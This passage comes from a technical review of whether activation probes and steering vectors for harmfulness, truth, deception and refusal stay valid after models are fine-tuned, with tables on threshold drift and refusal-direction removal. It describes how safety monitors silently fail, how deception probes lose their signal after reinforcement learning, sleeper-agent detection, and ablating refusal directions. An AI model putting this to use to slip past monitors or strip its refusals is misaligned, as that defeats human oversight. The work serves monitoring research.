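The probes still worked on the distilled models even though the activations had moved by roughly 16° to 38° on average, judging by the cosines in the previous section. By contrast, when Sahoo and colleagues added artificial noise, perturbations of only about 1° cut their classifier's AUC from 0.85 to 0.50. This is probably because random noise moves each input in a different direction, which mixes the classes together, while fine-tuning moves similar prompts in similar ways.

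### Harm or alarming words?

If harmful and harmless prompts use different vocabularies, a probe can separate them by their words alone. Fine-tuning doesn't change those words, so the probe's transfer is weak evidence about what the model represents. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* shows how easily this can happen. Its directions separated harmful prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUC of about 0.9 even at the earliest checkpoints, close to random initialisation.

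Tsatsos therefore trained classifiers on the text alone. The best one counted sequences of three to five characters and reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the base models' probes. The probes outperformed the text classifiers in all 32 comparisons (eight tests in each of four families), so on these prompts they detect more than vocabulary.

Tsatsos also fitted the probes on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal, where they had to separate 655 toxic prompts from 1,319 benign ones that merely sound harmful. AUC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. The Llama probe beat the classifier by only 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts, so they partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful. When ordinary instructions replaced these benign prompts,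 every probe had an AUC of at least 0.944. The choice of harmless examples changed the AUC far more than distillation or chat training did.

The frozen probes still transferred on this harder test, with AUC changes between −0.015 and +0.053. The largest gain, from 0.702 to 0.755 on the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, is misleading because a refit probe reached 0.815. Comparing only the frozen probe's scores before and after fine-tuning would show the improvement but miss the 0.06 gap. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, the frozen probe beat the refit one by almost 0.03. Both probes were trained on XSTest, and the refit probe evidently generalised less well to new prompts.

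### Truth, refused knowledge and sleeper agents

Probes for truth transfer at least as well. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with a supervised fine-tuned version and with the developer's final chat model. They fitted a probe, the difference of means between true and false statements, on five datasets covering subjects such as cities, inventors and translations from Spanish, and tested it on a sixth.

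On the supervised model, the frozen probe's accuracy ranged from 0.4 points below a refit probe's to 2.2 points above it. On the final chat model, the range was 2.3 points below to 3.8 points above. The frozen probe was more accurate in 8 of 12 comparisons. Accuracy is a stricter test than AUC because it depends on the threshold as well as the ranking. However, none of the six datasets consists of negated statements, for which *Represented but misread* found that the truth direction had changed its meaning. Du and colleagues also found that the refusal direction changed a great deal, but they tested it as a steering vector, not as a probe.

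Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied answers that chat models refuse to give, such as an estimate of a country's average IQ. They gave base versions of Gemma 2 and Yi a neutral sentence naming a country, an occupation, a politician or an invented person. They fitted a linear regression from the activations to the number the base model gives when asked directly. They then applied this regression to the chat model's activations and compared its predictions with the numbers the chat model gave after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its refusals.

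For many questions, the base model's probe predicted the chat model's answers about as well as a probe fitted on the chat model. It often did much worse for politicians and invented names, but probes fitted on the chat model were often poor there too. Unlike in the other transfers, the labels changed along with the model. If the chat model gives different estimates, the base model's probe will look worse even when the activations haven't changed. Shrivastava and Holtzman also report the correlation at whichever layer gave the best result, which somewhat inflates the scores of all the probes.

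An earlier paper, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024), tested a probe on sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then to do harm. According to Tsatsos, the probe was the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting prompts. It worked across sleeper agents with different hidden goals if they came from the same base model, but not across different base models. The test compared models trained from the same base, not a base model and its successor, but the result fits the idea that a shared starting point makes transfer possible.

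### A benchmark of small updates

Duan studied a different situation, in which an operator compresses or lightly fine-tunes a chat model that already has a working probe. Duan started with the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B and fitted probes on each for four properties: harmful requests, private information in the text, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse, which Duan calls refusal-compliance. The high-stakes prompts came from artificial templates.

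Duan tested twelve updates. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Three were LoRA adapters, one each for general instruction following, safe refusals and rewriting text to remove private details. Another three were the same adapters merged into the weights, and the last was a QLoRA adapter, trained on top of a quantised model. Duan fitted five probes at each of six layers, each on a different subsample. The full design had 2,880 combinations of model, property, update, layer and subsample, which Duan calls cells. Three of the quantised versions did not exist for Gemma, which left 2,520 cells.

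Before the main run, Duan defined a big drop as a loss of 0.05 AUC or more, and a failure as a final AUC below 0.70. After quantisation, 0.8% to 3.3% of cells had a big drop, depending on the type, and none failed. Big drops occurred in 43% of cells after LoRA, whether or not the adapter was merged, and in 54% after QLoRA. About one in seven cells failed after each kind of fine-tuning. A larger effect from fine-tuning is expected, because it is meant to change what the original model computes while quantisation is meant to preserve it, but the size of the difference is surprising.

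The signal mostly survived fine-tuning, but its direction moved. In 42 cells that Duan checked, refit probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Because the signal was still there, Duan could later repair the original probes without new labels.

The probes differed widely in how often they suffered:

| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | Median change | Separation lost | Cells with a big drop | Cells below 0.70 |
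|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 31% | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 12% | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 12% | 21% | 4% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8% | 0% |

*These figures include quantisation. The separation lost is the fall in d′ that corresponds to the two medians, so it is only approximate.*

Part of this spread comes from the AUC scale, which is compressed near its upper end. Under the formula for round clouds, a probe that starts at an AUC of 0.993 would have to rotate by about 50° to lose 0.05, while one that starts at 0.848 would have to rotate by only about 36°. Measured by separation, the last three probes lost similar amounts, between 8% and 12%, and only the probe for private information still differs clearly from the rest.

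Duan offers two possible reasons for that. The first is that private information is a narrow property, tied to particular strings of text, and may occupy low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. The second is that some of the adapters were trained to handle private information differently. This second reason can't be the whole explanation, because in a smaller follow-up the probe for private information lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC under each of three updates, only one of which was the privacy update. Training on a behaviour also doesn't always spoil its probe, since the safety adapters left the refusal probe nearly intact.

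The benchmark's 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight training runs, four on each of two models. The cells are not independent, because merged adapters are nearly the same models as unmerged ones, and the layers and subsamples share a model and an update. Duan repeated one adapter with three random seeds, and the median change varied by no more than 0.024.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies agree on the data they share. Duan's probe for requests that should be refused uses the same safe and unsafe XSTest prompts as Tsatsos, and it was the most stable of the four. The conflict is about harmful requests from other sources and about private information, which Tsatsos didn't test.

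How well a probe holds up clearly depends on the property it detects. Duan changed the property while keeping the models, updates, layers and token position the same, and the results differed greatly. But XSTest probes aren't always stable. Shire and Kim report that Bakker and Louizos also tested them under LoRA, on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and found average losses of 5 to 10 points of AUC. Bakker and Louizos's fine-tunes taught refusal with only 256 or 512 examples.

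The choice of layer probably doesn't explain why Duan and Tsatsos got different results. Duan used six fixed layers, while Tsatsos used the layer that worked best on the training prompts, which could have avoided weaker layers. However, Tsatsos also tested a simpler difference-of-means probe at every layer of every model, and its score never fell by more than 0.030. Shire and Kim examined 156 combinations of layer, dataset and model pair, mostly going from a base model to a chat model, and only two met Duan's criteria for a big drop or a failure.

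Token position is a more likely explanation for the difference between Duan's and Tsatsos's results. Duan's probes read a template marker after the request, while Tsatsos's read the request itself, and *Represented but misread* found much larger transfer losses at the end of a prompt than at the tokens of a text. Shire and Kim found something similar when they moved a probe from the OLMo 2 base model to its supervised fine-tuned version. AUC rose by 0.003 when the probe used an average over the request, but fell by 0.048 when it used the last position. They also reselected the layer and regularisation strength for the last-position test, so position may not account for all of that difference.

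Some evidence counts against attributing Duan's losses to the last token of the prompt. The truth probes of Du and colleagues also read the last token, and they lost almost nothing. However, their prompts contained four solved examples, which may have led the base model to prepare its answer much as the chat model does. In 12 cells where Duan read the model's response instead of the prompt, the losses were larger (0.082, compared with 0.030 for the prompt), so they aren't limited to the prompt's final token. A more direct test would average Duan's probes over the tokens of the request and change nothing else. Until someone runs it, token position and prompt format remain a plausible explanation with indirect support.

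The amount of training alone can't explain the conflict. DeepSeek's distillation used far more samples than a small adapter typically sees, yet it caused fewer problems for probes. LoRA isn't always harmful either. In nine LoRA runs on Mistral 7B by Shire and Kim, the median loss was about 0.009 and the largest was 0.047, compared with a median of 0.037 for LoRA in Duan's benchmark. Shire and Kim's probes averaged over tokens and were trained on 3,200 prompts, while Duan's were trained on at most about 600. Shire and Kim say their data can't separate the effects of model, dataset, task and amount of training, and they leave the difference unexplained.

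It is also possible that the probes had learned different things. Tsatsos tested probes on kinds of prompts absent from their training data, and those for the base models scored around 0.9. Duan's XSTest probe scored 0.99 on a more ordinary split of the data. A probe can score that high partly by relying on phrasing specific to the dataset, and nobody has tested whether such cues survive fine-tuning better or worse than more general signs of harm.

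### Which stage of training matters most

Supervised fine-tuning, the first of the usual stages, seems to affect probes most. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous conference submission, *Fighting the drift* (2026), that followed frozen probes through the supervised, preference and reinforcement learning stages of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B. Most of the gap between frozen and refit probes was already present after supervised fine-tuning. They describe another anonymous submission, *The base case* (2026), which reports that probes carried between the checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B still ranked prompts correctly.

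The two findings are compatible. If supervised fine-tuning mainly makes a property easier to read, a refit probe improves at that stage, while a frozen one does not get worse. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports such an improvement in OLMo 2 7B, where the accuracy of a probe for information given earlier in the prompt rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at the supervised stage and then levelled off.

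Probes for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model represents its prompt as a test, show the same break between the base model and its fine-tuned versions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions across the training stages of OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reasoning training were almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.998, but their cosine with the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. If each class's activations spread equally in every direction and a refit probe has an AUC of 0.92, a probe trained on the base model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned versions would score about 0.84 in the smaller model and 0.88 in the larger. These scores are predicted from the cosines rather than measured, and the distilled models above did better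 than such predictions.

When Shire and Kim moved probes from each stage of OLMo 2 to the next, and through the later stages of Tülu 3, AUC never changed by more than 0.003. Across all 18 of their main comparisons, which also include new releases of the same model, AUC changed by at most 0.006, although the old threshold often stopped working.

Deception probes may be an exception to this stability in the later stages. *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), a blog post about experiments by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on a coding task cut the AUC of deception probes on other tasks from 0.991 to 0.376. At 0.376, a probe scores the honest case higher than the deceptive one more often than not.

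## Does a probe's alarm threshold stay valid?

Many of the probes in the previous section kept their AUC after fine-tuning, but AUC doesn't show whether the threshold T, which the operator chose on the earlier model, is still valid. Shire and Kim tested fixed thresholds on updates of public models, and many of the thresholds failed even though the AUC hardly changed.

### How a small shift causes many false alarms

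Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share that reaches the threshold is

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ).

If we measure scores from the old harmless mean in units of the old standard deviation, then μ = 0 and σ = 1 before the update, and a false-positive rate of 1% requires T = 2.33. Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.5 to every score, both harmful and harmless. The AUC stays the same, but T is now 1.83 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and 3.4% of harmless prompts reach it. If fine-tuning instead multiplies every score by 1.2 and then adds 0.5, the AUC again stays the same, but T is (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and the false-positive rate is 6.4%.

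| Change in all scores | Target 0.1% | Target 1% | Target 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of −0.5 | 0.02% | 0.24% | 1.6% |
| Spread × 1.2 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Shift of +0.5 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 12.6% |
| Spread × 1.2, then shift of +0.5 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 17% |
| Shift of +1 | 1.8% | 9.2% | 26% |

*False-positive rates after the change, with the old threshold.*

The same shift in a probe's scores causes a larger relative error when the target false-alarm rate is lower. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies a rate of 5% by about 5, but a rate of 0.1% by about 18, because the normal curve falls proportionally faster further from its centre. This is a problem for operators with a lot of traffic, who need low false-alarm rates because nearly all of their requests are harmless.

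A probe with a high AUC can still miss many cases at a fixed threshold, even when the model hasn't changed. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), monitors had AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935 on two benchmarks, but with thresholds set in advance for a 5% false-positive rate, they detected only 64% and 72% of the cases they were meant to catch. A third benchmark had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, too few even for a 10% target. If none of them triggered an alarm, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 12%.

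If the threshold T is set on 1,000 harmless prompts to give a 1% false-alarm rate, chance alone can put the true rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Shire and Kim therefore split their harmless prompts 1,000 times, each time using one part to set T and the other to test it, and averaged the results.

### Eighteen comparisons on public models

Shire and Kim trained each probe on the earlier model to detect harmful prompts, chose its layer and threshold on that model, and applied all three unchanged to the updated model. They examined 16 updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on both datasets, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, making 18 comparisons.

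The first phase included six updates from a base model to its chat model and one from the Llama 3 base model to the Llama 3.1 base model. The second included four new releases of chat models and five single stages of post-training. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the rate at least doubled in 8 of the 9 comparisons in the first phase and 2 of the 9 in the second. It fell to half or less in one second-phase comparison.

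| Update | Prompts | False positives at 1% target, after ÷ before | Same at 5% target | Harmful prompts detected at 1% target, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First phase** | | | | |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | Aegis | 17.4 | 5.2 | 40% → 79% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 3.5 | 71% → 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | Aegis | 6.8 | 3.0 | 41% → 68% |
| Llama 3 8B base to Llama 3.1 8B base | Aegis | 3.2 | 1.8 | 42% → 57% |
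| OLMo 2 7B, base to chat | Aegis | 3.1 | 2.1 | 38% → 57% |
| Llama 3 8B, base to chat | Aegis | 2.4 | 1.8 | 42% → 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base to chat | Aegis | 2.2 | 1.8 | 41% → 54% |
| Llama 3 8B, base to chat | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 1.6 | 70% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | Aegis | 1.6 | 1.2 | 37% → 43% |
| **Second phase** | | | | |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 3.7 | 71% → 90% |
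| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 8B chat | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 1.6 | 77% → 84% |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | WildGuardMix | 1.2 | 1.2 | 73% → 74% |
| Qwen2 7B chat to Qwen2.5 7B chat | WildGuardMix | 1.0 | 0.7 | 74% → 70% |
| Later stages of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 (four updates) | WildGuardMix | 0.8 to 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 83% → 78% to 84% |
| Mistral 7B chat v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.06 | 0.1 | 74% → 37% |

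*The ratios are averages over the 1,000 divisions, so they differ slightly from the ratio of the average rates.*

The rate rose most for Mistral on Aegis, from 1.01% to 15.12%. If the scores were normally distributed and their spread stayed the same, their mean would have to shift by about 1.3 standard deviations to produce this increase. The AUC fell by only 0.0058, and it did not change by more than that in any other comparison.

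The probe also detected twice as many harmful prompts after this update, because scores had risen for harmful and harmless prompts alike. But its alarms became less reliable, which the detection rate alone does not show. If one request in a thousand is harmful, about one alarm in 26 would have been correct before the update and about one in 190 afterwards.

The opposite failure is more dangerous, and it occurred when Mistral's chat model was updated from v0.1 to v0.2. Detection fell by half, while the AUC only fell from 0.978 to 0.973. The most obvious sign for an operator would have been a drop in the number of alarms. This is a single case, and the update also changed how the model encodes token positions and how far back its attention reaches, so the result is weak evidence of how often fine-tuning has this effect.

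In four of the ten comparisons where the rate at least doubled, the increase is marginal, because the range across the 1,000 divisions includes ratios below 2. All four involve Llama models. Shire and Kim also chose the cut-offs of 2 and 0.5 after seeing the first scores, but the failures for Mistral, Gemma and OLMo 2 don't depend on the exact values.

The usual checks would have missed all of this. By Duan's AUC criteria, none of the 18 probes was out of date. CKA similarity between the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 base models was at least 0.993 at every layer, even though the false-positive rate tripled. The problem also affects nonlinear probes. With a small neural network as the probe, the false-positive rate at least doubled in 7 of the 9 first-phase comparisons.

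At a 5% target, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in only 5 of the 18 comparisons, as expected from the arithmetic above. This doesn't make a looser target safe, because a ratio of 5.2 for Mistral on Aegis means that the probe flags about a quarter of all harmless prompts. Shire and Kim also tested whether the updated model missed the target by more than the earlier model did through sampling error alone. On Aegis, 6 of the 7 updates did so at 5%, but only 2 did at 1%. Sampling error is smaller at 5%, which makes a real shift easier to detect, but they found that this doesn't fully explain the difference.

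### Why the two phases can't be compared

Going from a base model to a chat model may ruin a threshold while later updates mostly don't, but the two phases also differ in other ways that could affect the results. In the first phase, both models received raw text, which is unusual input for a chat model and might shift the scores by itself. In the second, chat models received their normal template, and the probe averaged over the user's message only. Most first-phase comparisons used Aegis, while all second-phase ones used WildGuardMix. Shire and Kim also selected the second-phase updates by a rule fixed in advance, but had no such rule for the first phase.

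Both increases in alarm rate in the second phase occurred where the input format changed along with the weights. OLMo 2 went from raw text to a chat template, and Llama 3.1 added a default system message. In the test where probes read the template's last position at a newly chosen layer, neither model's rate doubled, and Llama's fell by at least half. The same update can evidently make one probe raise too many alarms and another too few.

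Other evidence does support the idea that the first steps of post-training matter most. *The base case*, the anonymous submission on OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B, also tested fixed thresholds, with a target of 5%. According to Shire and Kim, it reports that the thresholds drifted less after updates to an already post-trained model than after updates to the base model. This agrees with the table, where the rate at a 1% target stayed between 0.8 and 1.1 times its earlier value in the four later stages of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3.

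### Shift and spread

To find out what had moved the false-positive rates, Shire and Kim tested a simple model that uses only the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores, which they call the two-moment model. It takes each harmless prompt's old score x and moves it to

x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ those after it. The model then counts how many of the moved scores reach the old T. It doesn't assume a normal distribution, because it keeps the shape of the old scores and only shifts and stretches them.

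Shire and Kim registered their predictions for the second phase in their own repository before they had any of its scores. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, their predictive model's estimate of the change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of cases. A version that shifts the scores without stretching them did so in 73%. Many of these cases were easy to predict because the rate hardly changed. In the 22 where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was within the same margin in 17 and the shift-only version in 9. A correction that only re-centres the scores will therefore often fall short, because it ignores important changes in their spread.

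The two-moment model explains a change but can't forecast one, because it needs the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it estimates. For operators, Shire and Kim built a check that uses a separate set of stored harmless prompts. It runs them through the updated model and compares the tails of two normal curves:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

In the example above, with a shift of 0.5 and a spread of 1.2, G is 6.4. The check gives a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. It needs no new labels and no harmful prompts.

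| Check | Warned when the rate had doubled or halved | Stayed silent otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's AUC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Normal-curve estimate G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above T | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

*Results for 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer in the first phase.*

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test tests for any difference between the old and new score distributions. It gives too many warnings because scores can change a lot without many prompts crossing T. Counting how many stored prompts now reach T works about as well as G. With far fewer than 1,000 stored prompts, G might work better, since it uses every score while the count depends on the few near T. However, G would also be more affected than the count by scores that aren't normally distributed.

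The error also depends on the kind of training data. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model with LoRA on general instructions from Alpaca and, separately, on safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times the target with the general data and 21 times the target with the safety data. Training for 100 or 400 steps did not increase the average error, so keeping a fine-tune short doesn't necessarily keep the threshold valid.

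With both datasets, the average activation of harmless prompts moved almost at right angles to the probe's direction. At layer 12, the cosine after 25 steps was −0.001 for the general data and 0.041 for the safety data. But the average moved far (29 units for the general data and 51 for the safety data, with each coordinate in units of its standard deviation), so even a cosine of 0.041 meant a shift of about 2.1 units along the probe's direction, compared with −0.04 for the general data. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful, but they present this as an interpretation and did only one training run for each dataset. If they are right, a harmfulness probe most needs checking after updates meant to improve safety.

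### Setting the threshold again

A misplaced threshold is easy to correct without changing the probe. The operator runs the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and picks a new T from their scores. With 1,000 prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in all nine first-phase comparisons. Realigning the activations, a more elaborate repair, often left the rate off target.

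The new threshold doesn't guarantee that the probe detects as many harmful prompts as before:

| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | Detected before the update | After it, old threshold | After it, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 40% | 79% | 35% |
| WildGuardMix | 71% | 89% | 63% |

In the other seven comparisons, detection at the new threshold was close to its earlier level or higher. Mistral's detection fell by about 4 and 9 percentage points, while its AUC changed by only 0.006 and 0.004. AUC averages over all thresholds, whereas detection at a 1% false-positive target depends on how many harmful prompts score above the threshold that 1% of harmless prompts exceed.

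Duan's benchmark shows a similar mismatch. For harmful requests, the median fall in AUC was 0.024, but the median fall in detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate was 10 percentage points. The second figure is rough because 1% of the approximately 150 harmless test prompts is only one or two prompts.

A new threshold recovers most of the accuracy lost when the scores shift, but little of the accuracy lost when the signal weakens. When Varshney shrank the signal in the artificial data to 30% of its original strength, the AUC fell from 0.804 to 0.670 and accuracy fell to 0.579. A new threshold raised accuracy only to 0.635.

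To distinguish a shift in scores from a weakened signal, Varshney recommends fitting a line that predicts each prompt's new score from its old one. After a pure shift, the line had a slope of 1 and fitted perfectly. When the signal had weakened, the slope was 0.45 and the line explained 72% of the variance. The fit matters as well as the slope, because an update that halved every score would give a slope of 0.5 with a perfect fit, and a new threshold would correct it completely. The test needs the old scores, so an operator has to save them before replacing the model.

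The stored prompts also have to resemble the harmless requests that the probe will see. Shire and Kim's *The base case* found that a new threshold restores the false-positive rate only if the prompts come from the population on which the operator validated the old one. After the update from Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini, the false-positive rate on WildGuardMix was only 1.2 times its earlier value, but the same probe flagged 2.2 times as many of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words. Tsatsos saw a similar rise on OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of its harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled successors.

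An operator without stored prompts might use live traffic instead, and set T so that the probe flags the same share of requests as before the update. In Shire and Kim's tests, this worked while harmful requests stayed at 1% of traffic. It failed when they rose to 5%, because they took up most of the fixed quota of alarms and pushed T up. The false-positive rate on Aegis fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the probe detected only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts.

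To measure how many harmful prompts the probe still detects, the operator needs to run labelled harmful prompts, not just harmless ones, through each new version of the model.

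## Do steering vectors still have the same effect?

Whether a steering vector still has the same effect depends on the behaviour. A vector that makes the Llama 3.1 base model accept false statements works just as well on the chat model, but one that makes the base model refuse harmless requests hardly works on the chat model. Vectors for reasoning give mixed results. Steering is harder to carry over than probing because it also depends on later layers, which fine-tuning may have changed.

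### Reading a direction and acting through it

Let m(x) be the quantity someone wants to change, such as how strongly the model favours "I can't" over "Sure" at the start of its answer. For a small push αr at one layer,

m(x + αr) ≈ m(x) + α g·r,

where g is the gradient of m, the direction in which a small change to the activation raises m fastest. A probe needs only the activations to stay separated along its weights. A steering vector needs g·r to stay large, and g depends on the weights of every later layer. Fine-tuning could leave the activations at layer 12 exactly as they were and still change g by changing layers 13 to 32. The old vector would then separate the same prompts as before and no longer affect the answer. Real steering uses large pushes, for which the formula is only rough, but they depend on the later layers in the same way.

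In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that indicates how much later layers contribute to a steering vector's effect. They trained a vector for the second-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which raised the model's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 14.3% to 36.9%. When they added the same vector after the last layer, so that no layer could process it, accuracy was about the same as the 29.4% reached with a vector trained for the last layer. Roughly a third of the original gain therefore came from how the last layer responded to the vector.

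A direction can also predict a behaviour without controlling it. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) examines refusal in chat models that can call tools. In every model tested, a low activation along the refusal direction predicted an unsafe tool call, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. But removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful prompts only in Command-R and, more weakly, in Mistral and Llama, while increasing them in Qwen and Gemma. Adding the direction made Qwen and Llama refuse harmless prompts but had no effect on Mistral or Gemma. The study compares model families rather than successive versions of one model, but it suggests that testing an old steering vector as a probe may not show whether it still steers the model.

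If the direction has rotated, how much of the effect is lost depends on whether the vector is added or projected out. Suppose the fine-tuned model responds only to a direction r̂, and the old direction b̂ has cosine similarity c with r̂. Adding b̂ moves the activation by c along r̂ and by √(1 − c²) perpendicular to it. Projecting out b̂ reduces a component s along r̂ to s(1 − c²), so it removes only a fraction c² of that component.

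| Cosine between old and new direction | Intended push from the same coefficient | Sideways shift per unit of intended push | Share removed by projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 0.3 | 90% |
| 0.74 | 74% | 0.9 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.7 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 4.9 | 4% |

If fine-tuning weakens a steering vector's effect, a larger coefficient can compensate, but it also shifts activations further in other directions, which may disturb other behaviour. Removing a direction by projection can't be strengthened this way, so we should expect it to fail sooner than adding a vector.

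### Truth and refusal in chat models

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery et al., 2023) introduced a method that adds a difference of means, computed from paired examples, to a model's activations. According to Du and colleagues, the paper found that the base and chat versions of Llama 2 have similar steering vectors for multiple-choice questions. This suggests that the vectors could transfer between the two models, but the only way to show that they have the same effect is to test one model's vectors in the other.

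Du and colleagues did the swap for truth. They showed each model four solved examples and then a statement to judge, and added or subtracted the truth vector at layers 8 to 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. For false statements, they measured the effect as

(P̃ − P) / (1 − P),

where P is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" before steering and P̃ the same difference afterwards. A value of 1 means that the model becomes certain the false statements are true. For true statements they used the mirror image of this formula.

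On the final chat model, the base model's vector had an effect of 0.66 to 0.90 across six datasets, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for refit vectors. The results were similarly close on a supervised fine-tuned Llama and on Mistral's chat model. The base vector did at least as well as the refit one in 17 of the 18 comparisons and was 0.03 lower in the other. As with the truth probes, the solved examples in the prompts may have helped.

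Refusal vectors gave very different results. Du and colleagues computed and applied them as Arditi and colleagues did. They tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry".

| Model being steered | Test | No steering | Refit vector | Base model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | remove, harmful prompts | 99% | 79% | 99% |
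| Llama 3.1 8B, final chat | remove, harmful prompts | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | remove, harmful prompts | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, chat | remove, harmful prompts | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | add, harmless prompts | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, final chat | add, harmless prompts | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | add, harmless prompts | 2% | 75% | 9% |
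| Qwen1.5 0.5B, chat | add, harmless prompts | 3% | 68% | 27% |

*Share of prompts that the model refused.*

Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions transfer poorly from base to chat models. This holds for the final Llama and Gemma chat models but is too strong for Qwen, where removing the base model's direction had nearly 90% of the effect of removing the refit direction. As expected, adding and removing the base direction affected the supervised Llama model differently. Adding it made the model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, while removing it changed nothing.

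Part of the failure comes from the base vectors themselves, not from fine-tuning. Removing the Llama base model's own refusal direction barely affected that model, lowering refusals of harmful prompts only from 21% to 17%. Adding the vector did work on the base model, where it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 59%. On the chat model it produced only 8%, so it did lose most of that effect. The Llama vectors also came from different token positions, the fourth from the end in the base model and the last in the chat model, which may have contributed to the failure. But in Gemma both vectors came from the last position at the same layer, and the base vector still failed.

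Refusal directions transfer better from chat models to their base models than the reverse. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which refusal directions from chat models affected their base models. If a base model's later layers already respond to the chat model's direction, the difficulty may be finding that direction from the base model's own activations. Base models refuse harmful requests less often than chat models, so the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts in a base model may capture more of the prompts' subject matter and less of the refusal.

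Once a model has learned to refuse reliably, its refusal direction seems to change little. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) follows published OLMo checkpoints from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Removing the direction had a negligible effect on the base model but a clear effect after supervised fine-tuning. The directions from all checkpoints after the base model were closely aligned with the final chat model's direction. However, removal lowered refusal much less in the supervised model than in the models trained further, so nearly the same direction can have quite different effects in size.

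Du and colleagues also moved the supervised Llama model's refusal vector to the final chat model. Adding it made the chat model refuse 98% of harmless prompts. Removing it lowered refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 36%, while removing the refit vector lowered them to 1%. Both models were trained from Meta's base model, the supervised one by the Allen Institute for AI and the chat one by Meta. The vector from the supervised model, which already refuses, thus worked far better in the chat model than the base model's vector did.

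### The method of post-training

Models fine-tuned from the same base model can respond differently to steering. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful requests: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method. The two supervised methods used the same 20,000 prompts, and ORPO used 11,179 pairs of answers from one of the same sources.

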